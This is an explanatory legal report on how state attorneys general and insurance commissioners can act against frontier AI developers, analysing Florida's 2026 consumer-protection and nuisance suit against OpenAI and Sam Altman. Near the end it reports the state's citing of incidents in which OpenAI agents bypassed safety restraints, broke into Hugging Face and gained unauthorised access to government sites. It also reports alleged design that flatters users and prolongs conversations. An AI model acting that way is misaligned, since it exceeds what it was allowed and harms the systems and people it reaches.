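# What state attorneys general and insurance regulators can legally do about frontier AI

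## Powers of attorneys general and insurance regulators, and how federal law limits them

In the United States, the state and federal governments both regulate business. At the state level, two officials do much of this work. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can investigate and sue companies on behalf of the state and its residents. The insurance commissioner licenses insurers and oversees their prices, policies and conduct. Most of the laws they enforce, which cover consumer protection, charities, professional licences and insurance, predate chatbots by decades.

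Attorneys general have begun to use those laws on AI companies. *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026), a July survey by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, describes offices applying consumer protection, antitrust, privacy and licensing law to AI products without waiting for new statutes. Some of the companies involved are frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Florida has asked a court to halt OpenAI's model development. Whether a state can get such an order depends on fairly old rules about what its officials may do, and on how far federal law displaces those rules.

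### Where an attorney general's authority comes from

An attorney general draws authority from the state constitution, statutes and the common law, the rules that judges built up case by case and that American states adopted from England. The constitutions of 44 states establish the office, according to *Common Law Powers* (Myers, 2018), a chapter of the attorneys general's own handbook. Many of those constitutions give the officer only the duties "prescribed by law", so the office's powers depend a good deal on how courts read that phrase.

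Florida's courts and the federal courts that apply Florida law read the attorney general's powers broadly. In the 1970s the state's attorney general brought an antitrust case against major oil companies on behalf of state agencies and local governments, without their express consent. The companies argued that he had no authority to do so, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Shevin v. Exxon* (1976). The court held that an attorney general may typically do whatever the public interest requires, and has wide discretion in judging what that is, unless the legislature has taken a specific power away.

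Myers treats *Shevin* as the majority rule, but the states vary. The legislature can remove the attorney general's common-law powers in Kansas and Tennessee, but not in Illinois. Wisconsin's attorney general has no common-law powers and acts only under statutes, and Washington's supreme court took the same view of its own attorney general in 2011. A Wisconsin attorney general therefore needs a statute that authorises a suit against an AI company, while one in Florida can sue without one, relying on a general duty to protect the public. Even in Florida, the state must still name a law that the company broke.

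States can also sue on behalf of residents who have not sued for themselves, a power called *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"). It began in common law, and legislatures have since written it into state and federal statutes (PYMNTS, *Parens Patriae Standing of Attorneys General*). The state needs its own stake in the case, which the Supreme Court called a "quasi-sovereign" interest in *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982). That interest can be the health or economic well-being of residents in general, but not one customer's private grievance. The District of Columbia's attorney general also has this power, under a ruling reported in Myers's *Recent Powers and Duties Decisions* (2018).

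### The tools

The most common tool in AI matters is the UDAP law, a state statute against unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade or commerce. Every state has one. The treatise *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws* sorts them into two broad groups: "Little FTC Acts", which follow the statute of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, and acts that follow a uniform text on deceptive trade practices. Before legislatures passed these laws, mostly between the 1960s and the 1980s, a cheated customer usually had to prove common-law fraud, including the seller's state of mind.

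*Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?* (Frazier, 2025) describes UDAP laws as "technology agnostic", meaning they apply to chatbots without amendment. Frazier also sees it as an advantage that they target practices that harm consumers and leave research alone. But this focus is a weakness for anyone worried about the most capable models. Because the statutes regulate trade or commerce, a model that a developer trains and keeps in-house, with no customers and no advertising, is a much harder target than one on sale.

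An investigation often begins with a civil investigative demand, an order for documents or testimony that an attorney general can issue before filing a lawsuit. Companies have traditionally had to fight these demands in state court, but in April 2026 the Supreme Court allowed some recipients to sue in federal court. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded information about the donors of First Choice, a religious nonprofit that runs pregnancy centres. The Court held that the demand itself injured the group's First Amendment right of association, which was enough for First Choice to bring a federal suit. The holding, set out in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), concerns who may sue and leaves open whether the demand was lawful. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026)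 reported that by June the group had returned to the trial judge to ask for an order blocking the demand. An AI company could try the same route, but it would need a comparable First Amendment injury, and a request for safety test results looks rather different from a request for donors' names.

If the attorney general sues and wins, the usual remedies are an injunction, restitution and civil penalties. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a temporary injunction applies while the case is pending. Restitution returns money to customers. Every state allows injunctions and restitution, according to *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), a survey of all the UDAP laws by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

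Civil penalties, which go to the state, vary much more. When Carter compared the statutes, the maximum for a first violation ranged from $1,000 in Maryland, Missouri, Pennsylvania and a few other places to $50,000 in Illinois, where the state had to prove intent to defraud to get the full amount. Rhode Island allowed no civil penalties. Some of these figures have changed since. How a court counts violations matters more than the maximum, because the maximum usually applies to each violation. If a million users read one misleading statement by a developer, a $1,000 maximum per violation allows a penalty of $1,000 if the court counts statements and $1 billion if it counts readers.

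The Institute for Legal Reform (2020), an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that multiplying penalties this way lets states turn a single act into a multimillion-dollar penalty whether or not it misled or harmed anyone. Carter credits the same multiplication with making small penalties a deterrent. Both describe the law accurately. A company with hundreds of millions of users has more to fear from this multiplication than almost any defendant the drafters had in mind, which helps explain why companies settle.

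Much of the practical rule-making happens through settlements. A company can agree to change its product, publish warnings or submit to audits, and the state avoids the risk of losing at trial. The attorney general often has wide discretion over these agreements. Myers describes an Illinois case in which an appeals court let the attorney general control and settle consumer fraud claims that a local prosecutor had brought. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, attorneys general have openly said that they consider lawsuits and substantial settlements the most effective way to regulate AI at this early stage.

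UDAP laws have gaps that vary by state. As of 2018, Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming required the state to prove, in all or many cases, that the business acted knowingly or intentionally. That requirement would be a problem in a case about model behaviour that the developer did not foresee. Courts in Michigan and Rhode Island had interpreted an exemption for regulated businesses so broadly that the statutes covered almost nothing. However, 28 states and the District of Columbia let an agency write rules that declare particular practices unfair or deceptive. An attorney general there could in principle issue a rule on chatbots without new legislation. Some of these states have barely used that authority. Carter found that Mississippi had never adopted a rule and North Dakota had adopted only one, on retail price advertising. Florida repealed most of its rules in 1996.

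Attorneys general also have several powers older than UDAP law, including the power to sue over public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares. In 1868, a New York court listed this among the office's common-law powers, along with enforcing trusts and revoking corporate charters for violations of their terms. States have had mixed results with nuisance claims against makers of harmful products. Rhode Island lost its case against lead paint manufacturers in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it caused harm. A developer that runs its model on its own servers would find that defence harder to use than one that lets anyone download its model.

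States can also bring antitrust cases under their own statutes, and under federal law on behalf of residents. Attorneys general have limited criminal powers. *Conduct of Litigation* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2018) notes that local prosecutors handle crimes in most states, and that the attorney general supervises them in only some states.

Money and expertise also limit what attorneys general can do. Frazier, who prefers enforcement by attorneys general to new AI statutes, concedes that many offices lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

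### What counts as deceptive

The usual test for deception comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and is "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The test does not require proof that anyone was actually misled.

When a company aims a product at a specific group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC judges the message as an ordinary member of that group would understand it. Fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. The agency presumes that express claims are material and also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. It generally does not challenge obvious exaggeration, or puffery. A company can therefore probably advertise "our most thoughtful model yet," but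 it probably cannot legally claim that the model passed a test the company never ran.

An omission is deceptive when the missing fact makes a claim misleading or a reasonable expectation about the product false. The FTC stated explicitly that not every omission is deceptive, even where the information would benefit consumers. An attorney general therefore cannot use deception law to impose a general duty on developers to publish everything they know about their models' risks.

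### What counts as unfair

Unfairness law is better suited than deception law to cases where a company has described its product honestly but the product still does harm, because it does not require a false impression. The FTC (1980) set out the modern test in a letter to two senators. The practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

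Substantial injury usually means financial harm, but unwarranted risks to health and safety can also qualify, as can a small harm to a great many people or a significant risk of concrete harm that has not yet happened. Speculative harms do not qualify, and emotional distress ordinarily does not either. A state that sues over what a future model might do would have to argue that the risk is significant rather than speculative, and the FTC's letter offers little guidance on how to tell the two apart. When the agency weighs benefits, it also considers the burdens a remedy would place on society, including "reduced incentives to innovation", a phrase developers will probably quote.

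Congress wrote the injury test into federal law in 1994. In the 1970s, according to a later account on the FTC's website, the agency had begun to "legislate" against practices it thought contrary to public policy. It then used a looser standard, which came from a 1964 rule on cigarette advertising and is still known as the Cigarette Rule. The FTC asked whether a practice offended public policy established by statutes, the common law or other sources, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it substantially injured consumers, competitors or other businesses.

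Many states never made the switch, though the number is unclear. An American Bar Association newsletter (2013) counted sixteen that had adopted some version of the older rule, while Wiggin and Dana's *The Second Prong of the Cigarette Rule* puts the number at a majority of the states with Little FTC Acts. In those states, an attorney general has more ways to argue that a practice is unfair. For example, a statute on child safety or medical licensing could serve as evidence of the public policy that a chatbot offends, even if the statute itself does not apply to the company.

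The older rule also covers injured businesses, whereas the federal test refers to injury to consumers. This difference matters more for AI than it did for cigarettes, because when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, that company may never have been the developer's customer.

New York's general consumer statute used to cover only deceptive acts. An act in force by March 2026 extended it to "unfair" and "abusive" ones. The definition of unfairness largely follows the FTC's, but HSF Kramer (2026) noted that it does not require injury to consumers, and DLA Piper (2026) read it as protecting non-consumers too. An amendment has weakened that reading. According to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*, the legislature deleted both the clause on injury to non-consumers and a statement of purpose that rejected a court-made rule limiting the attorney general to "consumer-oriented"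 conduct.

When Carter surveyed the states, a few, including Virginia and Delaware, had no general ban on unfair practices. Attorneys general there had to rely on a deception claim or a more specific statute.

### What insurance commissioners control

Most of an insurance commissioner's powers depend on the power to license insurers. A company ordinarily needs a licence from the commissioner to sell insurance in a state, and the commissioner can attach conditions to that licence, suspend it or revoke it.

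The commissioner monitors solvency, meaning whether the insurer will have the money to pay claims, by examining its accounts and requiring it to hold enough capital. If the insurer fails, the commissioner can ask a court for control of it. For many kinds of insurance, the company must also submit its prices and policy wording to the state for review, which is called a rate and form filing. Some states require it to wait for approval before selling, and others let it sell once it has filed. State law typically forbids rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The commissioner also oversees market conduct, which covers how the insurer advertises, sells policies and pays claims, and can send examiners to inspect its files and fine it for violations they find.

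Surplus lines insurance is largely exempt from rate and form review. Insurers not licensed in the state sell these policies, which cover unusual risks, through specially licensed brokers.

These powers give the commissioner little direct authority over a technology company. A firm that sells an insurer a model for setting prices or sorting claims takes on no insured risk and collects no premiums. It has no rates to file and generally needs no insurance licence that the commissioner could revoke. The commissioner can hold the insurer responsible for the tool, and require it to keep records, test the model and obtain information from the vendor by contract. This puts pressure on the vendor indirectly, through its customer. Legislatures can extend the licence requirement, and many have done so for outside firms that administer claims or compile data for setting rates. Commissioners are now working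 through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) on a plan to oversee vendors of these models. The NAIC drafts model rules, which are not binding until a state adopts them.

The powers of the two offices overlap, and the offices sometimes conflict. Carter's survey found that 21 states exempted insurers from the UDAP law, which left their conduct there largely to the commissioner. In Minnesota, by contrast, the attorney general sued insurers over the commissioner's objection, and in 2000 a court upheld the suit on the ground that no other state officer controls the attorney general's decision to sue.

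### How federal law can block a state

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, divides preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, into express and implied forms. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces certain state laws. Implied preemption has two forms. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate, as they have for nuclear safety. Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve.

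*Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case about airbags, shows how these rules fit together. The federal car safety statute bars states from enforcing safety standards that differ from the federal ones. Its savings clause, which keeps certain state laws in force, provides that complying with a federal standard does not excuse a carmaker from common-law liability. An injured driver sued Honda because her car had no airbag. The Supreme Court held that, given the savings clause, the statute did not expressly preempt her claim. It still ruled against her because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that plan. A savings clause in a federal AI bill may likewise not protect every state lawsuit it appears to cover.

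States start with some advantage, because courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace their traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it made that purpose clear. Adkins and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and that in 2016 the Court suggested it does not apply to express preemption clauses.

Preemption is ordinarily a defence. The state sues in its own courts, the company argues that federal law blocks the claim, and the state judge decides. Raising the defence does not by itself move the case to federal court, because federal jurisdiction normally depends on the plaintiff's claims, not on the company's defence. Under a separate and much rarer doctrine, "complete preemption", a few federal statutes displace state claims so thoroughly that courts treat them as federal from the outset, which lets the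 company move the case to federal court. The Supreme Court has recognised this for certain claims about union contracts, employee benefit plans and interest charged by national banks, none of which concern AI. The choice of court matters because a company will often prefer a federal judge to one in the home state of the official suing it.

Federal law also limits states in ways other than preemption. AI companies invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech, and they may invoke Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, however, leaves regulation of the business of insurance mainly to the states.

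Each of these state powers raises three questions. Does it apply to a company that develops a model, or only to those who sell or use the model in a regulated trade? Has a state used it against a developer, and if so, did that lead to a court order or a settlement, or only a letter? Does federal law block it?

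## Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office called the case the first of its kind by a state. The case is in Highlands County circuit court, a state trial court. In response, OpenAI expressed sympathy for the families involved and promised to keep improving safety, according to Top Class Actions (2026), a website that follows consumer litigation.

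Uthmeier did not rely on an AI statute. Of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), four fall under the state's UDAP law, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and six under the common law and the state's nuisance statutes. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the privacy group EPIC cited the suit as support for its long-held view that "No law has an AI exemption." Keller Postman, a private litigation firm, signed the complaint alongside the state's lawyers, an arrangement that can help an attorney general with a small staff.

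### The four consumer protection counts

The UDAP law covers "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering, providing or distributing goods and services. Offering ChatGPT to the public easily meets that definition. The state alleges that millions of Floridians use it, including tens of thousands of children under 13.

Florida alleges unfair practices in the first count. The state's courts have used two tests for unfairness, and the attorney general pleads both. *PNR v. Beacon Property Management* (2003) applied a version of the old Cigarette Rule, under which courts consider public policy and ethics as well as injury. *Porsche Cars v. Diamond* (2014) applied the FTC's newer injury test. The older test suits the state better because the newer one requires it to weigh ChatGPT's benefits against the harms. So far the state has only asserted that the harms are greater.

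Most of the alleged conduct concerns ChatGPT's design. The state alleges that the free version has no age check and that children can easily get harmful information from it on self-harm, eating disorders and mass murder. It also alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to agree with users and prolong conversations, because longer conversations yield training data and paid subscriptions.

The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that in early 2024 OpenAI learned of a coming Google release and moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before it. The state says that OpenAI then evaluated the model for one week instead of the months it needed, and that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks before a release, later admitted that the process was "squeezed".

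If Florida proves this, a court could examine a frontier developer's internal safety process under a general consumer statute. The evidence is thin so far. The state took most of it from press reports rather than from documents or testimony it gathered itself. The state also has yet to connect the rushed testing to the two Florida murder cases it describes, because neither suspect is among the five people it names as GPT-4o users.

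The second count, for unconscionable practices, uses a test from contract law. Under *Basulto v. Hialeah Automotive* (2014), a contract is unconscionable only if one side lacked a meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. Florida argues that OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and that children cannot bargain over them. To show that the terms unreasonably favour OpenAI, Florida cites misleading safety claims and missing safeguards. These are not contract terms, so this count looks like the weakest of the four.

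The third count is for deception, which Florida's courts judge by much the same test as the FTC. The state cites a social media post saying that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A judge might dismiss Altman's line as puffery. The claim about teenagers is harder to dismiss because it concerns safety and evidence can contradict it. Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely represented its safety testing as adequate. On that theory, the GPT-4o story would support a deception claim if the state can point to a specific false statement.

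Florida also treats the chatbot's use of "I" and emotional language as a false claim to have human characteristics. That theory is largely untested and, if it succeeded, would apply to nearly every chatbot on the market.

The fourth count uses the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). COPPA requires online services to notify parents and obtain verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed to children and to operators with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's information. Under Florida's UDAP law, breaking another law against unfair or deceptive practices is itself a violation, so the state can use COPPA as the standard while enforcing only its own statute. Florida alleges that OpenAI starts collecting data as soon as a user begins typing, before the user has opened an account or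 seen the terms of service, and never obtains a parent's consent.

The parties will probably dispute whether OpenAI had "actual knowledge". Florida infers it from widespread reporting that children use chatbots. OpenAI can respond that knowing some users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is a child. The FTC's guidance helps OpenAI because under it, general-audience services need not investigate visitors' ages.

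The UDAP law does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, which could narrow all four counts under it. Florida's most serious allegations concern suicides and killings, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. OpenAI will probably argue that the exclusion removes these events from those counts. The state can reply that it wants penalties and an injunction, not compensation for the injured. The exclusion may also explain why Florida added common-law counts, which have no such limit.

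### The common-law counts

Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused. Florida alleges that OpenAI failed to design a safe product, test it adequately or warn of its risks. In a separate count for gross negligence, the state also alleges that OpenAI consciously disregarded people's safety, and reserves the right to seek punitive damages on that count.

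Florida bases its authority to bring these claims on the broad public-interest power that the federal appeals court recognised in *Shevin v. Exxon*. That power allows the state to sue, but it does not establish that OpenAI owed the state a duty. People allegedly harmed by ChatGPT can bring their own cases, and some have. A court may ask what Florida itself lost, or which general interest of its residents it represents.

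Two counts allege strict liability, which makes the seller of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida also alleges that the risks outweigh the benefits and that a safer design was feasible: a chatbot without the features Florida objects to. In the failure-to-warn count, it alleges that OpenAI did not warn about self-harm, violence and dependence.

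These two counts fail if ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI took that position in three private suits over the university shooting and also argued that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, go forward, at least where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

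The ninth count, fraudulent misrepresentation, concerns the claim about teenagers' safety. Fraud in Florida requires that the speaker knew the statement was false. The state alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known", but showing only that OpenAI should have known is not enough for fraud.

The last count is public nuisance, which the state defines as an annoyance to the community or harm to public health. It matters because a court can order abatement, which means ending the nuisance. Florida precedent weighs against the claim. Miami-Dade County sued gun makers for nuisance and asked a court to order them to redesign their guns. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), an appeals court rejected the case as an attempt to regulate firearms through the judiciary, and noted that the makers did not control how criminals used the guns. OpenAI has far more control, because it runs ChatGPT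 on its own servers and can change how the chatbot answers. But the objection to regulation by judges applies just as much to the case against OpenAI, and perhaps more once the state asks a court to supervise model development.

### Why Florida sued Altman, and the criminal inquiry

Florida is also suing Altman personally on every count except fraud, so his own money is at risk. Florida courts can hold an individual liable under the state's unfair and deceptive practices (UDAP) law if he took part directly in the practice or had the power to control it. The state alleges both, saying that Altman personally decides which ChatGPT features go into production and that he overruled the safety staff on GPT-4o.

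A long part of the complaint covers Altman's earlier career and his brief dismissal in November 2023 by OpenAI's board, which said he had not been candid with it. Much of this would draw objections at trial, because rules of evidence generally bar a party from using someone's past behaviour to show that he acted the same way again.

Altman also has a jurisdictional defence that the company lacks. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), Florida's Supreme Court held that the out-of-state president of the company behind 7-Eleven did not have to defend a suit in Florida over acts he had performed elsewhere as a corporate officer. The rule has an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. The state left Altman out of the fraud count, so it will have to rely on its other allegations of deliberate wrongdoing to meet that exception.

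The criminal inquiry began before the lawsuit. On 21 April 2026 Uthmeier accused ChatGPT of acting as an accomplice in the university shooting by giving the suspect advice on weapons, timing and location. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) adds that he was considering whether the corporation itself could be criminally liable. State prosecutors issued subpoenas about how OpenAI trains its model to handle users' threats to harm themselves or others. They also asked for organisation charts and lists of the employees who worked on ChatGPT on three dates, including the day of the shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

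A prosecution would be much harder to win than the civil case. Florida treats a person who helps with a crime as guilty of the crime itself, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended the crime to happen. A chatbot's helpful answers do not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. When it filed the civil suit in June, the Florida Attorney General's Office described the criminal investigation as ongoing. In late September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described charges only as possible.

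### How the penalties scale

Florida's UDAP law allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. "Wilful" is a low bar because it includes cases where the defendant should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The statute does not settle what counts as one violation when a company reaches millions of people through the same product. The numbers in this table are hypothetical and only illustrate how much the total penalty depends on how violations are counted.

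| What the court counts | Hypothetical number | Maximum at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advertisements | 50 | $500,000 |
| Florida users under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| All Florida users | 3 million | $30 billion |
| Conversations, at 100 per user | 300 million | $3 trillion |

The last total is more than three times the $850 billion at which the state values OpenAI. No court would order a company to pay that much, because a judge can set each penalty far below the maximum and the Eighth Amendment, which the Supreme Court applied to state fines in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), forbids fines grossly disproportionate to the offence.

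Courts in other states have still imposed large penalties. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications. At that rate, one violation for each of three million Florida users would bring $3.75 billion in penalties.

Each unit would require different proof. If the state counts advertisements, it needs little more than copies of them. If it counts users, OpenAI will ask how many of them ever saw a misleading claim. The natural unit for the COPPA count is the child, since OpenAI would have needed consent from each child's parent, but the state would have to prove how many children there were.

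### To federal court and back

OpenAI moved the case to federal court. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, the company was fighting to keep the lawsuit away from a state jury. A defendant can do this, which is called removal, only if the plaintiff could have filed the case in federal court. Companies often qualify because they and the plaintiff are citizens of different states, but a state government is not a citizen of any state. OpenAI therefore needed a question of federal law, and the COPPA count appeared to raise one.

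Florida had drafted its complaint with this in mind, disclaiming every federal claim and stating that it cited federal statutes only as evidence of public policy and standards. COPPA lets state attorneys general sue under it directly, but only in federal court, and Florida expressly declined to use that power.

A federal judge in Fort Pierce sent the case back to state court in September 2026 (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*; Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). According to Mealey's, the judge did so because the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on the violation of a federal law, and because complete preemption did not apply.

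The first ground has a close precedent. In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families sued a drug company for negligence under state law and cited its violation of federal labelling rules as proof. The Supreme Court held that this did not make the case federal, partly because Congress had given private citizens no right to sue under the labelling statute. Florida's claim has the same structure, but the match is imperfect because an attorney general can sue under COPPA.

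COPPA is also unlikely to qualify for complete preemption, because its preemption clause displaces only state liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal rules, implying that some state liability survives. A company ordinarily cannot appeal when a federal judge sends a case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction. Other attorneys general can copy Florida's approach by pleading only state law and citing federal statutes as a standard of conduct.

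### The preemption defences that remain

The September ruling means the case will proceed in state court, where OpenAI can still argue that federal law defeats particular claims. Its most specific argument rests on COPPA's preemption clause, which bars states from imposing liability on an online service for activities COPPA covers if that liability is inconsistent with how COPPA treats those activities.

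A federal appeals court in California interpreted the clause narrowly in *Jones v. Google* (2023). Parents had sued under state law over data that Google allegedly collected from children on YouTube. The court held that a state law is not "inconsistent" with COPPA when it forbids the same conduct, even if it adds its own remedies. The FTC supported that reading. The decision does not bind Florida courts, but it is the most detailed appellate ruling on the point. Its reasoning fits Florida's fourth count well, because the order the state seeks on children's data repeats the federal requirements almost item by item.

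Claims that go further than COPPA are more vulnerable to preemption. Florida's first count alleges that ChatGPT lacks age verification. If COPPA lets general-audience services operate without checking ages, OpenAI can argue that state liability for failing to check is inconsistent with COPPA. Florida would answer that its complaint about age checks concerns harmful content as well as data collection, and that COPPA regulates only data. Claims about teenagers are safer still, because COPPA covers only children under 13.

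OpenAI can also raise the First Amendment and Section 230 as defenses. These defenses don't depend on COPPA and could affect any count based on what the chatbot wrote.

### The motion to halt model development

On 28 September 2026, less than three weeks after news of the judge's ruling, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the central request as a bar on OpenAI and Altman developing AI models without "third-party guardrails". Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists the others. Florida wants OpenAI to

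- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- end the chatbot's human-like manner, including its first-person language
- stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

These requests largely follow the June complaint, except for the ban on minors and the request about development. In June the state asked for an end to unlawful practices "in the State of Florida", limits on children's data and honest warnings. It did not mention new models, though its standard request for other appropriate relief could cover them.

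*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion also cites new evidence of several incidents in which OpenAI's models bypassed safety restraints. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In others, agents attempted to hack US government websites and gained unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. The state also cites a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

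A party's own statements are generally admissible against it, so Florida can use what OpenAI disclosed about its agents. But a newspaper's account of what unnamed people said is hearsay, so the state would need a witness or internal records to prove the larger number.

Uthmeier's lawyers also quoted the company's leaders against them. OpenAI and Altman had publicly supported slowing down, and the motion describes them as having "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Shortly before the filing, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had more safeguards and "alignment improvements". Walker and Lotz quote a company spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that OpenAI would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

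Florida can argue that the pause shows its order would burden OpenAI little and that the company itself sees the danger. OpenAI can argue that an emergency order is unnecessary because it has already stopped. But a company can end a voluntary pause at any time, so the pause does not settle the motion. Supporting slower development in general also does not amount to consenting to supervision by a Florida judge.

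### The test for a temporary injunction

A party that wants a temporary injunction in Florida must normally show a substantial likelihood of winning the case, a likelihood of irreparable harm without the order, the lack of an adequate remedy such as money, and a benefit to the public interest. The state has an advantage on irreparable harm and the lack of an adequate remedy. Florida appeals courts have often presumed irreparable harm when a government body enforces a statute that provides for injunctions, as the UDAP law does. The judge may also excuse the state from posting a bond, which a private plaintiff usually must provide to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Without a bond, OpenAI could lose a great deal of money under a mistaken order and not be compensated.

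Likelihood of success is harder to show, because the state has to connect each part of the order to a claim it will probably win. The connection is direct for the parts on false statements about safety and children's data. The part on model development is supported only by the nuisance count and the allegations about GPT-4o's testing, neither of which concerns rogue agents.

Federal courts will not grant a preliminary injunction on a matter outside the issues in the lawsuit, a rule that goes back to *De Beers v. United States* (1945). A Florida judge would probably take a similar view. The state could then amend its complaint to add the incidents and ask for a limit on development.

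The injunction's wording could also be too vague. Florida's procedural rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, because a defendant who disobeys risks punishment for contempt. The order would have to define "developing" a model and state who counts as independent and which guardrails suffice. Otherwise, OpenAI could not tell whether a small experiment or an update to an existing model violated the order.

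The motion appears to have still been undecided in early December 2026, since no hearing or ruling was known. Either side could appeal a decision without waiting for a trial.

### Whether a Florida court can restrain development in another state

OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, and all five companies Florida sued are Delaware entities. A Florida court needs authority over the defendant, and the claim must be connected to Florida.

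Claims about ChatGPT as Floridians use it have a strong connection to the state. In *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a company that serves a state's market can face suit there over a product that injures residents, even if it designed, made and first sold that product elsewhere. But if a model exists only on OpenAI's servers and no Floridian has used it, OpenAI can argue that a claim about training it does not arise from anything the company did in Florida.

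The location of the training would not by itself prevent the judge from restricting it. Courts can order a defendant over whom they have jurisdiction to do or stop doing something elsewhere, as the Supreme Court confirmed for federal courts in *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952). The dispute is over whether Florida law forbids the training. The UDAP law regulates advertising, offering and distributing, which do not include training a model, so the state would have to treat training as a step towards a product that OpenAI will offer in Florida.

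The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. This further limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly prohibits protectionism, and an order against OpenAI would not favour Florida businesses over outsiders. Companies have long argued that it also bars a state from regulating in a way that controls business in other states.

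The Supreme Court rejected the broad version of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina had to change their barns or stop selling to California. The pork producers argued that a law with such effects on other states was almost automatically invalid. The Court disagreed, noting that many ordinary state laws influence conduct elsewhere. It also upheld the dismissal of the producers' claim that the law's burdens clearly exceeded its local benefits, although the justices in the majority disagreed on the reasons.

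*Ross* gives Florida considerable support for imposing conditions on what OpenAI sells to Floridians. If the state required independent testing before OpenAI could offer a model in ChatGPT there, and OpenAI chose to apply that test to every model worldwide, the wider effect would probably not invalidate the requirement.

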